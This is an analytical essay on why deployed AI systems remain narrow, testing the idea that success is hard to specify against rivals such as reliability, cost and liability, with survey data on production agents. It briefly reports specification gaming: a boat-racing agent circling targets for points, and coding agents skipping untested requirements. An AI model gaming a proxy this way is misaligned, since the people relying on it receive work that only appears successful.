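# Why Deployed AI Stays Narrow: Unspecified Success and Its Rival Explanations

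## The claim and the terms it uses

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that does one task or a few closely related tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples. General-purpose AI is a single trained model that people can use for many unrelated tasks, from summarising a report to writing a program, without rebuilding it. Until a few years ago, almost every AI product in use was narrow. General-purpose models now have about a billion users, but the jobs that companies and public bodies give them are often small and tightly restricted. One of several competing explanations starts from the difficulty people have in saying what a good result would be.

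The claim is that deployed AI stays narrow because nobody can say in full what success in a complex task requires. On this account, developers need some statement of success to train a system and to find out whether it works, so they keep to tasks where success is easy to state.

Winning a game of chess is easier to define than running a good medical practice. The rules of chess define checkmate, and a short program can check for it. A medical practice has to cure people, keep waiting times down, stay solvent, notice symptoms that patients don't mention, and do right by someone who would trade two years of life for being able to walk. Two good doctors would probably not list the same goals, let alone give them the same weights. Zachary Lipton used the undefined goal of a doctor to make this argument in *The Hard Problems AI Can't (Yet) Touch* (2016).

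Success in complex work goes partly unstated, whether people or machines do the work. Clinics hire new doctors without giving them a complete definition of good medicine. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021), a brief from a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, likens the difficulty to what economists call principal–agent problems, where one party delegates a task to another whose understanding or incentives may differ. So the claim needs a further premise to explain anything specific to machines. That premise might be that machines fill in the unstated part worse than people do, or that builders cannot tell when a machine has filled it in badly.

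Roitblat (2025) offers such a premise in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. He argues that current models depend on people to supply well-structured problems, and that they succeed because people have solved most of the problem beforehand and left the model "only simple computations". His argument concerns the prospect of human-level general intelligence rather than what companies deploy, but it carries over fairly naturally. If a person has to structure every problem first, companies will deploy AI where somebody has already done so.

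### Specification, proxies and checking

A *specification* is a statement, written before the work begins, of the conditions a result must meet to count as success. CSET gives an easy case, the website puzzle in which a visitor picks out the picture tiles containing a traffic light. The designer can write down precisely what counts as a right answer. For many other tasks, the nuances of what the designer wants are hard to express in precise, mathematical language.

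People also say "specify" when they mean the method rather than the result, which causes a lot of confusion. Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability* (2025), writes that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether it followed a rote, easily specified procedure, as typing and bookkeeping did. He is referring to specifying the steps. A modern chess program built on a neural network contains no written procedure for winning, but its makers specified exactly what counts as a win. In this report, "specify" always refers to the result.

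*Complete success* is a result that meets every requirement its user would insist on, including those the user never stated. For example, a patient who asks for something to help with sleep does not add that it must not react badly with their heart tablets. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, distinguishes three kinds of specification. The ideal specification perfectly matches the creators' wishes, the design specification is the one they use to build the system, and the revealed specification is whatever best describes how the finished system behaves. The paper defines misspecification as any departure of the revealed specification from the ideal one.

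That definition is wider than the claim needs. A system can depart from the ideal because its builders wrote down the wrong thing, or because they wrote down the right thing and the system does it only seven times in ten. Only the first is a specification problem. A rival explanation covers the second, which is a problem of *reliability*, meaning how often a system succeeds when it repeats a task or chains many steps together. The two can look identical to a user, who gets a bad result either way.

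When builders cannot state what they want, they usually fall back on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for success such as a test suite or user ratings. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing video game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as their proxy for racing well. The program learned to circle through the same few targets and never finished the race. Scoring well on a proxy without doing what the builders wanted is called *specification gaming*.

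*Verification* is checking whether a finished result is a success. The checker may be a program, another model or a person. Verification is separate from specification, though the two are easy to confuse because a good specification often makes checking trivial. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI with mathematical safety guarantees, formally separates them. In its framework, a safety specification describes which effects on the world are acceptable, a world model describes how the system affects the world, and a verifier produces a proof that someone else can audit. A flawless specification may have no workable verifier, and a person can recognize a good result on sight even if they could never have written the specification.

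The last basic term is *agent*, meaning a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a company database, over several steps towards a goal. The European Commission points out that the term has no legal definition and that people apply it to quite different things. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would seem to include a thermostat. One from 2023 requires that nobody has specified the system's behaviour in advance. This requirement again concerns the method, since an agent may be free to choose its own steps while its success condition is as clearly defined as checkmate.

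### Narrow in what sense?

The question "Is AI still narrow?" has at least three answers, depending on whether it refers to the model, the product or the permissions.

A narrow model has learned to do one thing. *General-purpose AI models*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a model trained to spot faulty components on a production line. Such a model cannot draft a letter, even if its owner allows it to. The boundary is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of this kind to several related tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats self-driving cars as narrow systems and excludes them from its scope.

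A narrow product offers its users one thing, whatever the underlying model could do. A system has narrow permissions when its operator lets it take only a fixed range of actions, or only a few steps before a person checks. A job with narrow permissions is a *confined role*, and even the most general model can fill one.

Whether Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, counts as narrow depends on whether we look at its models, the product or its permissions. Amazon says Rufus runs on general language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Amazon's own Nova, together with a custom model that draws on the product catalogue and customer reviews. The models are therefore largely general, but the product was a shopping assistant, and its early permissions were limited. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's Unhelpful AI Shopping Assistant*, a review of an early version, criticised Rufus for being unable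 to put an item in the basket or reorder a past purchase, which Amazon's older voice assistant, Alexa, had done for years. People can cite the models as evidence that AI is no longer narrow, or these limits as evidence that nothing has changed. The product's scope has since changed too, as Amazon is combining Rufus and Alexa into one assistant with a shared memory, according to its *About Alexa for Shopping*.

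The early Rufus fits the claim poorly because it could not add an item to a user's basket, a task whose success condition is about as easy to write as any. This is one product at an early stage, and the feature may have been unfinished. Still, it shows that permissions can be narrow for reasons other than difficulty in stating success.

EU law makes roughly similar distinctions. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a general-purpose system as one that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. It also defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider declares, including its context and conditions. This is the closest of the three terms to permissions, although a business that installs the system may allow it to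 do less than the provider declares.

Breadth and freedom do not rise together, either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (how far the system acts without direction), efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), goal complexity (how intricate an aim it can pursue), and generality (how many kinds of task it handles).

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
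|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These numbers are two researchers' judgements about models that are now old, so their exact values should not carry much weight. The pattern is still interesting, because the Waymo car is both narrower and more autonomous than either language model. The car has to balance safety, speed, traffic law and passenger comfort as conditions change, so a simple goal cannot be what allowed Waymo to remove the driver. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the same underlying model can have a hugely different profile depending on its tools and surroundings. Much of the narrowness in deployed AI therefore comes from decisions people made about the system, and only partly from the limits of the model.

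### What exactly is hard?

"Nobody can fully say what success requires" is also ambiguous. It can mean three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The *objective reading* is that nobody can write down what to aim for. The medical practice is the standard example because people disagree about how to trade length of life against quality of life, and the right trade may differ from patient to patient. Working harder on the wording would not settle this, because there is no agreed answer to write down.

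On the *conditions reading*, the aim is clear, but nobody can list everything else a good result must satisfy. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to clear old files off a shared drive. Everyone agrees on the aim, but nobody thought to mention the folder that the lawyers need for a court case, or the spreadsheet that looks abandoned but feeds the payroll every March. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for environments with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all. A longer list does help here, but it is never complete. An experienced employee copes by guessing what the manager would have said, or by asking. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the ability to interpret underspecified objectives at the top of their scale of goal complexity, so they treat it as a matter of degree. If they are right, the conditions reading describes a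 gap in ability that better models could close.

On the *checking reading*, somebody can state the goal, but nobody can feasibly check whether a given result meets it. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", which is easy to propose but would take years to test for benefits in a general population. An essay, likewise, may take longer to fact-check than to write. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse.

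Agreement on what a good solution is, however, has little to do with checking. It is the same as the objective reading, and a task that lacks it fails before anyone checks a solution. Another of Wei's examples has a problem under the conditions reading. He writes that building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can verify that the photos load, but a quick look leaves out requirements such as keeping private messages from leaking and staying up when ten million people log on at once.

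The readings also lead to different predictions. If the obstacle is writing the objective, AI should stall wherever people disagree about what is good, even if checking is easy. If the obstacle is listing the conditions, systems should do well in closed settings but fail on unusual cases nobody foresaw. If the obstacle is checking, AI should do well at anything people can judge quickly and accurately, even if no one could have written down the standard beforehand. Later sections test each reading separately.

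### The rivals, and what there is to explain

Other explanations don't depend on success being hard to specify. One is reliability: a system may fail too often even when everyone knows what it should do. Bengio and colleagues report that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level many high-stakes settings require. Another is cost, since running a general system and paying people to monitor it can cost more than the job is worth. Liability gives a company reason to restrict any system whose mistakes it must answer for, and regulation can have the same effect. CEE Legal Matters notes that the burden of the EU's AI Act may depend largely on a system's intended purpose, a concept from product safety law that is hard to apply to systems with no specific purpose. The organisational explanation is that firms are slow to make the changes to data, workflows and responsibilities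 that they need before they can hand over more than a small part of a job. Older explanations of why AI stalled cite the explosion of possibilities a program must search, the lack of common sense, and the work of writing knowledge down by hand.

These explanations have to account for both which tasks people have automated and when they automated them. Karpathy's account of both is that hand-written software automated what people could specify as a procedure, while trained software automates what they can verify, provided that the system can start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. AI therefore advances quickly in mathematics and code, but lags in strategic work and tasks that depend on context and common sense. Any explanation based on specification has to account for the shift from specifying to verifying. Recognising a cat in a photograph was no easier to define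 in 2015 than in 1985, yet it went from hopeless to routine in that time, so something other than the definition changed.

Another term, freedom, means how much a system may do before a person steps in. An explanation could identify every automated task correctly without explaining why a car drives itself through a city while a shopping assistant with much broader knowledge is not allowed to change what is in the basket.

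To test the claim, people must also be able to judge how well specified a task is before they know whether a machine has managed it. Otherwise, they could call the tasks AI already does easy to specify and the rest hard, which would make the claim circular and impossible to disprove.

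## What is deployed in 2026: general models in confined jobs

Most people who knowingly use AI in 2026 use a general-purpose model. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In early November Adam Fry, who runs the company's consumer products, put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months before, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The claim that the models in use can each do only one thing is out of date, since anyone with ChatGPT can have it draft a complaint to the landlord, explain a blood test and fix a spreadsheet formula.

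A chat assistant has narrow permissions all the same. It writes the complaint, and a person decides whether to send it.

### Personal agents

Two products launched in 2026, Meta's Muse in August and OpenAI's Dots in September, loosen that limit by acting for their users across many kinds of errand. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, within the accounts the user has connected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Both products can access a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

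More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. That took a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). This is fast, but the total is under one per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, and opening an account takes much less commitment than handing over a credit card. Dots require a subscription of at least $20 a month. ChatGPT has a little over 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg story, so roughly eleven in twelve ChatGPT users cannot have a Dot.

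Until 2 December, Dots cost at least $100 a month, and the reasons OpenAI gave had little to do with defining success. Fry had called Dots "compute-heavy" and said a wide release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI now routes many tasks to cheaper models, one of which costs about a seventh as much as its older flagship on the harder everyday errands. It also says it spent the autumn working with its $100 subscribers to make Dots more reliable.

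Forlini reports that OpenAI measures its agents on modest errands such as booking a class, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. The product is very general, but these tasks are fairly easy to state. Most people could describe a successful grocery order, though a parent whose child has a nut allergy would want to include that.

### Single-task systems at scale

Older, single-task AI is still widely used. Ranking systems choose which posts people see on Facebook and Instagram from a much larger pool. Meta's four main apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Veiga. That figure overstates how many people see a ranked feed, because it includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use mostly for messages. But even half of it would be more people every day than ChatGPT reaches in a week. Banks run similarly unnoticed fraud detectors on card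 payments, using a model's score to approve or block each one. Some of these systems may well include a language model by now, but each still does a single job.

The fraud detector fits the claim quite well, because either the cardholder made the payment or somebody else did, and a cardholder who has been robbed usually complains. The recommender is a poor fit. Clicks and viewing minutes are easy to count, but they are proxies, and nobody has written down what a good feed for a fifteen-year-old would be. In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, though the settlement concerns social media in general and not the ranking system alone. Recommenders are among the most widely used AI systems, and their builders went ahead with a convenient proxy while success stayed undefined, which shows that a job can be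 narrow without being well specified.

### What employers let agents do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of general models in working jobs. It is based on interviews with 20 teams whose agents had real users and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the interviewed teams had agents in full production and six were running pilots, on jobs ranging from insurance claims to chemical data to tuning database queries. The main findings rest on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so the number of answers behind each figure varies a lot.

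| Finding | Result | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Used a model off the shelf, with no further training | 14 teams | 20 interviewed teams |
| Used a fixed workflow | 16 teams | 20 interviewed teams |
| Ran at most 10 steps before a person stepped in | 68% | 60 surveyed systems |
| Ran fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 surveyed systems |
| Relied on people to evaluate results | 74% | 31 surveyed systems |
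| Used another model as a judge | 52% | 31 surveyed systems |
| Used rule-based checks | 42% | 31 surveyed systems |

(Respondents could name several ways of evaluating results, so those shares add up to more than 100%.)

The models in these systems were general-purpose. Ten teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which were among the best available at the time of the interviews, and two said the models already met their needs without further training. Developers then narrowed the systems by writing out the sequence of tasks in advance, giving the agent a limited set of tools and putting a person at the end of the process. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. One of these agents diagnoses faults in running software, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which an engineer carries out. About half the surveyed systems served the organisation's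 own staff, often because mistakes do less harm there and someone is nearby to catch them.

The experimental systems in the survey were more likely than the deployed ones to run for tens of steps or to have no explicit limit. Pan and colleagues infer that teams try out more autonomy in development and cut it back before release. That is plausible, although the survey compared different systems and did not follow the same ones over time. Interviewees attributed the limits to the complexity of the problems, agents' tendency to plan the same job differently on different runs, and delay.

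One interviewed team had built an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works by itself within each stage, but it cannot reorder the stages or change their purpose. A second model scores how confident the system should be in each output, and experts see the low-scoring cases plus a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Building a test set took months of collecting and labelling data, because the field is regulated and has little public data. Once the agent is running, real feedback arrives late, as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient.

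The team fixed the outline of the job, which was easy to write down, and delegated to the machine the judgement of what is "medically necessary", which two doctors might dispute. A simple version of the claim would predict that the machine gets the clear-cut parts and people keep the rest. The team apparently still needed somebody to look at the doubtful cases, which fits the checking reading much better than the objective reading.

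Other findings in the study support this, with exceptions. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely. That agent works in a sandbox, moving code from one version of a data-processing system to another, and automatic tests check whether the new code is good enough. Most of the other teams had no such fast check. But the team that tunes database queries also had compilers and test suites to check its agent's work, and it did not give the agent the same freedom. Fast checks may be necessary for letting an agent explore freely, but they don't seem to be sufficient.

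The reasons people gave for building agents also suggest that builders prefer goals they can measure. Of 66 respondents with deployed systems, 80% wanted higher productivity and only 12% wanted to reduce risk. Pan and colleagues point out that a team can measure time saved by comparing two durations, while showing that a risk has gone down may take a long trial. This is some of the study's best evidence for that preference, but it is not very strong, because managers would presumably want higher productivity even if risk were just as easy to measure.

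When asked to rank their difficulties, 38% of respondents put "core technical performance" first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main bottleneck. But only 29 people answered, so 38% is 11 people, and the category covers speed, scale and computing resources as well as reliability. A survey also can't separate unreliable agents from poor ways of checking them. A team learns how reliable its agent is by telling good results from bad ones, so a team with no good way of checking will experience that as a reliability problem too.

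### How far the study reaches

Pan and colleagues found their interviewees through their own professional networks and at events for people who build agents, and most of the teams were in the Americas. They looked for successful deployments, so their sample would miss projects that failed because nobody could say what the agent was for. The samples are also small. Even if the 60 systems behind the 68% were a random draw, the true figure could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower. Each system counts once, whether it serves a few hundred people or a million. The study is good evidence that tight limits were normal among competent teams in 2025, but it doesn't measure what share of all agent work was done under such limits.

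Survey results also depend on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows that even the leading companies disagree. OpenAI's definition covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires that the language model direct its own process and tool use. By Anthropic's definition, many of the 16 fixed workflows would arguably not be agents, since a developer had already settled the process. A survey that included only self-directing systems would have found fewer confined ones simply because it had excluded most of them.

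The biggest problem with the interviews is their age. The last one took place in November 2025, and the models in these systems are now several generations old. If the teams restricted their agents because the models made too many mistakes, those restrictions should now be going away. Muse and Dots suggest that some have, at least for household errands.

Change at work may be slower. Teams told Pan and colleagues that their prompts and tests become tailored to one model's behavior, so a newer model can break a working workflow. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones for that reason. A better model also doesn't speed up an insurer's decision or remove limits set by law or contract. Pan and colleagues suspect that human review may last as a deliberate part of the design, and not just as a stopgap.

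An experiment from November 2026 gives some idea of the limits with a current model. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship and had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, describes telling it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes a month of the owner's time. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are about to fund. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Then it started setting up scheduled tasks and asked whether it could begin sending public-records requests to local governments.

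At that point Mollick had it build a demonstration instead. The instruction had set a clear target, with a dollar figure and a deadline, but it had not mentioned the customers, and Mollick worried that the business would take their money and give them something poor in return. This is an example of the conditions reading, though not a pure one, because Mollick also doubted that Fable could keep up with all the tasks in sales and marketing, which is a doubt about reliability. Either way, a very general model ended up with narrow permissions because the person in charge was not ready to let it continue.

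### Does a language model count as narrow?

Some writers would call Fable a narrow system anyway. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independent monograph from May, argues that making models larger has produced only "broader narrow intelligence". To count as more than narrow, Kriuk says, a system must cover a wide variety of tasks, adapt to a new task without a person retuning it, and change its own structure to suit the problem. Kriuk accepts that large models have triumphed on coverage, but argues that they fall short on adaptation because a person still has to adjust settings such as the prompt, the further training or the documents the model should look up. Kriuk also argues that they have made almost no progress on structure, since a 70-billion-parameter language model remains a language model even when a decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no questions) would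 suit the problem better.

The point about adaptation accurately describes how companies use these models. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, people wrote the prompts for 79% of deployed systems, sometimes with a model's help. Of the 33 systems that reported a prompt length, about half had prompts under 500 tokens, or a few hundred words, but four had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens. According to the interviews, long prompts tend to grow over time as teams add guardrails, exceptions, policies and specialist instructions. We would expect this under the conditions reading, in which the list of requirements gets longer every time the system meets a case nobody had foreseen. The evidence is thin, though, because only four systems had prompts that long.

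Kriuk's proposal has problems as a definition of narrow. It treats rebuilding a system and telling it in plain words what is wanted as the same kind of human tuning, although the two are very different. A doctor covering for a colleague needs a morning's briefing on how the clinic works, and nobody would call the doctor a narrow intelligence for that. The decision-tree example is also weaker than it looks, because a language model with access to a programming tool can write a decision tree and run it. Kriuk concedes that no existing system is free of human settings, and if every system is therefore narrow by definition, the narrowness of deployed systems needs no further explanation.

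Graded scales avoid that problem. On the generality scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use, a level 1 system has mastered one task but cannot transfer its skill even to a closely related one. Level 2 covers a family of related tasks, level 3 several quite different domains, and level 4 most human cognitive domains. They place both language models at level 3. They also summarise a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2024, which rates breadth separately from skill. On that scale, AlphaGo is narrow but performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, while the chatbots of the time were general but only about as good as an unskilled person.

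On the first of these scales, the insurance team used models with level 3 breadth for a job at level 2 or lower. An explanation of narrow deployment has to account for that gap.

General models had become much more skilled by late 2026. Mollick defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. This definition excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs, since computer work is only part of them. Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets this standard, and uses "Jagged AGI" for a system that is expert in most areas but falls well short in others. The evidence is a handful of demanding one-off projects, assessed by the person who set them. Graded tests of real work are a better guide to how often such a model succeeds, but the projects do show what kinds of gaps remain.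 Mollick finds that these are no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course, with 6,000 pages of reading, that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Fable produced a website covering all 35 major works on Auden's list, with annotations drawn from Auden's published scholarship, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and when Mollick asked for something beautiful, Fable made a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. Mollick wonders whether the cause was a difference in taste, a failure to specify what was wanted, or a weakness in the AI, and says it is sometimes hard to tell.

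The original request asked, in words any teacher would have understood, for something fun and engaging that would teach poetry without punishing the student. Fable had other agents check each factual claim against its source, but it had no similar way to test whether the course was fun until Mollick looked at it.

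## The case that unspecified success keeps systems narrow

In the 1950s, AI researchers were already sorting problems by whether they came with a test for solutions. John McCarthy (1956), in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, called a problem well-defined if there is a test that confirms any correct solution in a finite number of steps. Given an incorrect solution, the test may reject it or never finish.

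### Problems with and without a test

In principle, a computer can solve any well-defined problem that has a solution by testing every possible answer, switching between tests so that one that never ends does not hold up the rest. McCarthy compared this to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays. The method is far too slow to be practical, partly because a yes-or-no test does not show whether a wrong answer was close. Having a test for success is therefore not enough to build a machine that can solve the problem in practice.

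McCarthy also conceded that some worthwhile problems are not well-defined, such as those with more or less satisfactory answers where nobody can tell in a reasonable time whether an answer could be improved. A lot of office work is probably like this. In a 1982 commentary, McCarthy recalled spending most of the summer of 1952 on a different idea, machines that use knowledge of facts. He could not make it definite enough, so he "decided to explore this more limited domain". Researchers seem to retreat to problems they can state, as this argument says companies do.

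Marvin Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, likewise assumed that each problem came with a systematic way to decide whether a solution was acceptable. Most of the experiments he reviewed were on problems of that kind, such as proving theorems and playing games with precise rules. He also considered a weaker aid, a "comparator" that only picks the better of two attempts. A comparator does not define a goal, but if its choices are consistent, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, a machine can make progress and do the best it can in the time allowed. The machine also needs some way of using past results to decide what to try next. Under these conditions, a machine may be able to improve at a task even if nobody can define success at it.

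In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Herbert Simon (1973) asked what a machine could do when there was no test. He held that a well-structured problem needs, first, a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must also be able to represent the possible states, moves and relevant knowledge, and all of this must take a practicable amount of computing. Even chess meets these requirements only in part. A program can recognise checkmate, but in the middle of a game it can't work out the best move for certain, so it picks the one with the highest approximate score.

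Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The client mentions the size of the family, perhaps the number of rooms, and a budget, which Simon says the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2. There is no criterion for a good design at that point, and the architect finds the criteria during the work. When designing the heating, the architect remembers or looks up the indoor temperature to maintain and the coldest weather to expect, and for a while the problem is quite well structured. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed battleships. The Sea Lords set the speed, range and armour, then about fourteen departments added their own requirements and settled the conflicts at conferences.

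Simon writes that problems become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". If people do the preparing, the machine gets one prepared piece, and the resulting system is narrow. Roitblat makes much the same argument about current models.

Simon himself drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought a machine with a large memory, and the ability to recognise when something in it was relevant, could prepare the pieces for itself without any new kind of mechanism. He and his collaborator Allen Newell also answered the objection that the real problem-solving lies in the preparation. If it did, they argued, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be difficult, since the preparation would carry over to the rest. This answer works well for puzzles but less well for commissions like the architect's, where each client wants something different.

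### The rowboat and the winged horse

Some aims are clear but still hard to specify. McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, asked what has to be true for someone to cross a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. The list of conditions can grow until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone could still think of another. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

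He illustrated it with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to an "inventive dunce", who proposes walking upstream to a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. When McCarthy excludes bridges, the dunce suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When he is shown the official solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

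The winged horse and the leak are different kinds of omission. A winged horse would get everyone across, so it passes the stated test, and people reject it because of an unwritten rule. A leak is a reason an acceptable plan might fail. A machine that learns by trial and error can discover leaks, because a boat that sinks fails the test even if nobody had thought of leaks. It can't discover the rule against winged horses that way, because a plan that uses one passes the test. So faults in the rowboat were mainly a difficulty for programs that planned from written facts, while missing requirements on the result, the subject of the conditions reading, are a difficulty for learning systems too.

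To solve this problem, McCarthy proposed a formal rule for jumping to conclusions, which he called circumscription. If the known facts force only certain things to have a property, the reasoner assumes that nothing else has it. When the property is being able to stop the boat, the reasoner assumes the boat is usable unless the facts imply that something is wrong with it. This conclusion is a guess, and the reasoner has to withdraw it on learning of a leak. McCarthy thought people reason like this all the time. He thought an intelligent system should be able to cope with the endless list, and he did not expect anyone to finish writing it.

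### One number to maximise

Lipton applied the worry to machine learning in a 2016 essay for KDnuggets. He argued that the two main methods of the time, learning from labelled examples and learning from rewards, both require somebody to know in advance which single quantity the system should maximise to succeed. In image recognition, that quantity is the share of images the system labels correctly, and in Go it is winning.

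Lipton could not find a suitable objective for training a program to work as a doctor. The program would need a reward as each patient's outcome became known, and somebody would have to decide how that reward weighs revenue against health. If a life has infinite value, Lipton points out, the doctor should see every patient for free. Conversation is no easier. A program trained to maximise engagement, the obvious choice, might find that insulting people keeps them talking. A good conversation may be kind, or informative, or build a lasting relationship, and perhaps unpleasantness should be penalised, but nobody knew how to measure any of this.

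Lipton named personal assistants, conversation and medical decisions as areas where AI had made comparatively little progress. Until people learned to state the objectives in these areas, AI might "remain confined to more isolated, low-level pattern recognition problems". Lipton worded the claim carefully, and described these in the title as problems AI can't touch *yet*.

Mike Loukides and Ben Lorica took a similar view in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, also published in 2016. They wrote that moving from narrow to general AI would not be easy without well-defined goals and a way to measure whether a system had met them. Their version is less precise than Lipton's because they were partly discussing how to define intelligence itself. They also called driving to the store a "poorly defined task", but Waymo's cars now make that kind of trip without a driver.

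### Too long to write, or impossible to agree

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) give two reasons why some tasks are hard to specify, as part of their wider argument for specialised systems in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*.

Length is one of them. They define a formal specification as a program that takes any other program and returns whether it does what is wanted, and they measure the specification's complexity by the length of the shortest such program. They cite a conjecture that many tasks would need more than a million lines. For comparison, the EU's AI Act is 144 pages long, and it is not formal and, according to its critics, far from complete.

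The other reason is that people want different things from content moderation or a recommendation feed, and nobody has good data on how those wishes are distributed. Many people may not even know which specification they would prefer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest specifying who decides and how. Societies wrote constitutions and rules for making and changing laws without ever settling on the correct punishment for every crime. One of their examples in software is WeBuildAI, which lets a charity's donors, recipients, volunteers and organisers jointly decide who receives donated food.

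The length limit corresponds roughly to the conditions reading of the claim, and the disagreement limit to the objective reading. Both limits seem real, but they may not keep systems narrow. The tasks that El-Mhamdi and colleagues call extremely hard to specify include drafting emails and translating languages, and AI does both on an enormous scale. A specification too long for a person to write may still be short enough for a model with billions of parameters to learn. El-Mhamdi and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that machine learning can encode procedures that people find hard to describe.

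Translation is an especially awkward case for the claim. Lipton lists it among the tasks with a clear objective, because a program can score a translation by how closely it matches reference translations. El-Mhamdi and colleagues place it among the tasks without one. Both have a point, since translations can be scored, but the score is only a proxy and a sentence can have many good translations. If an accepted proxy is enough to make a task count as well specified, though, Lipton's line separates tasks with a known good proxy from tasks without one, and it can move as soon as somebody finds a new proxy.

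### From a vague aim to a small product

Together, these arguments give one way a vague aim could lead to a narrow product. For example, a hypothetical hotel chain might want software that handles guests' complaints well.

Nobody at the chain can write down what "well" means. Guests should leave satisfied, but the chain can't refund everyone, and a receptionist wrongly accused of rudeness deserves a fair hearing. Without an objective, the developer can't score the software's attempts, so there is no training signal. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for coding agents, suggests how single requirements within a task can also lack a training signal. An agent may recognise an unstated requirement and skip it anyway, because test-based rewards give no credit for behaviour that no test covers.

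The chain also has no acceptance test, an agreed check that a buyer runs before putting a system to work. If a salesman offered it two rival products, the chain could not tell which handles complaints better, or whether either is good enough.

So the developer drops deciding what to offer the guest, then drops writing the reply, and keeps only sending each complaint to the right department. The product is narrow because routing is the part whose success the chain can measure. The chain has ten years of records to train the system on, and it can count how many complaints reach the right desk.

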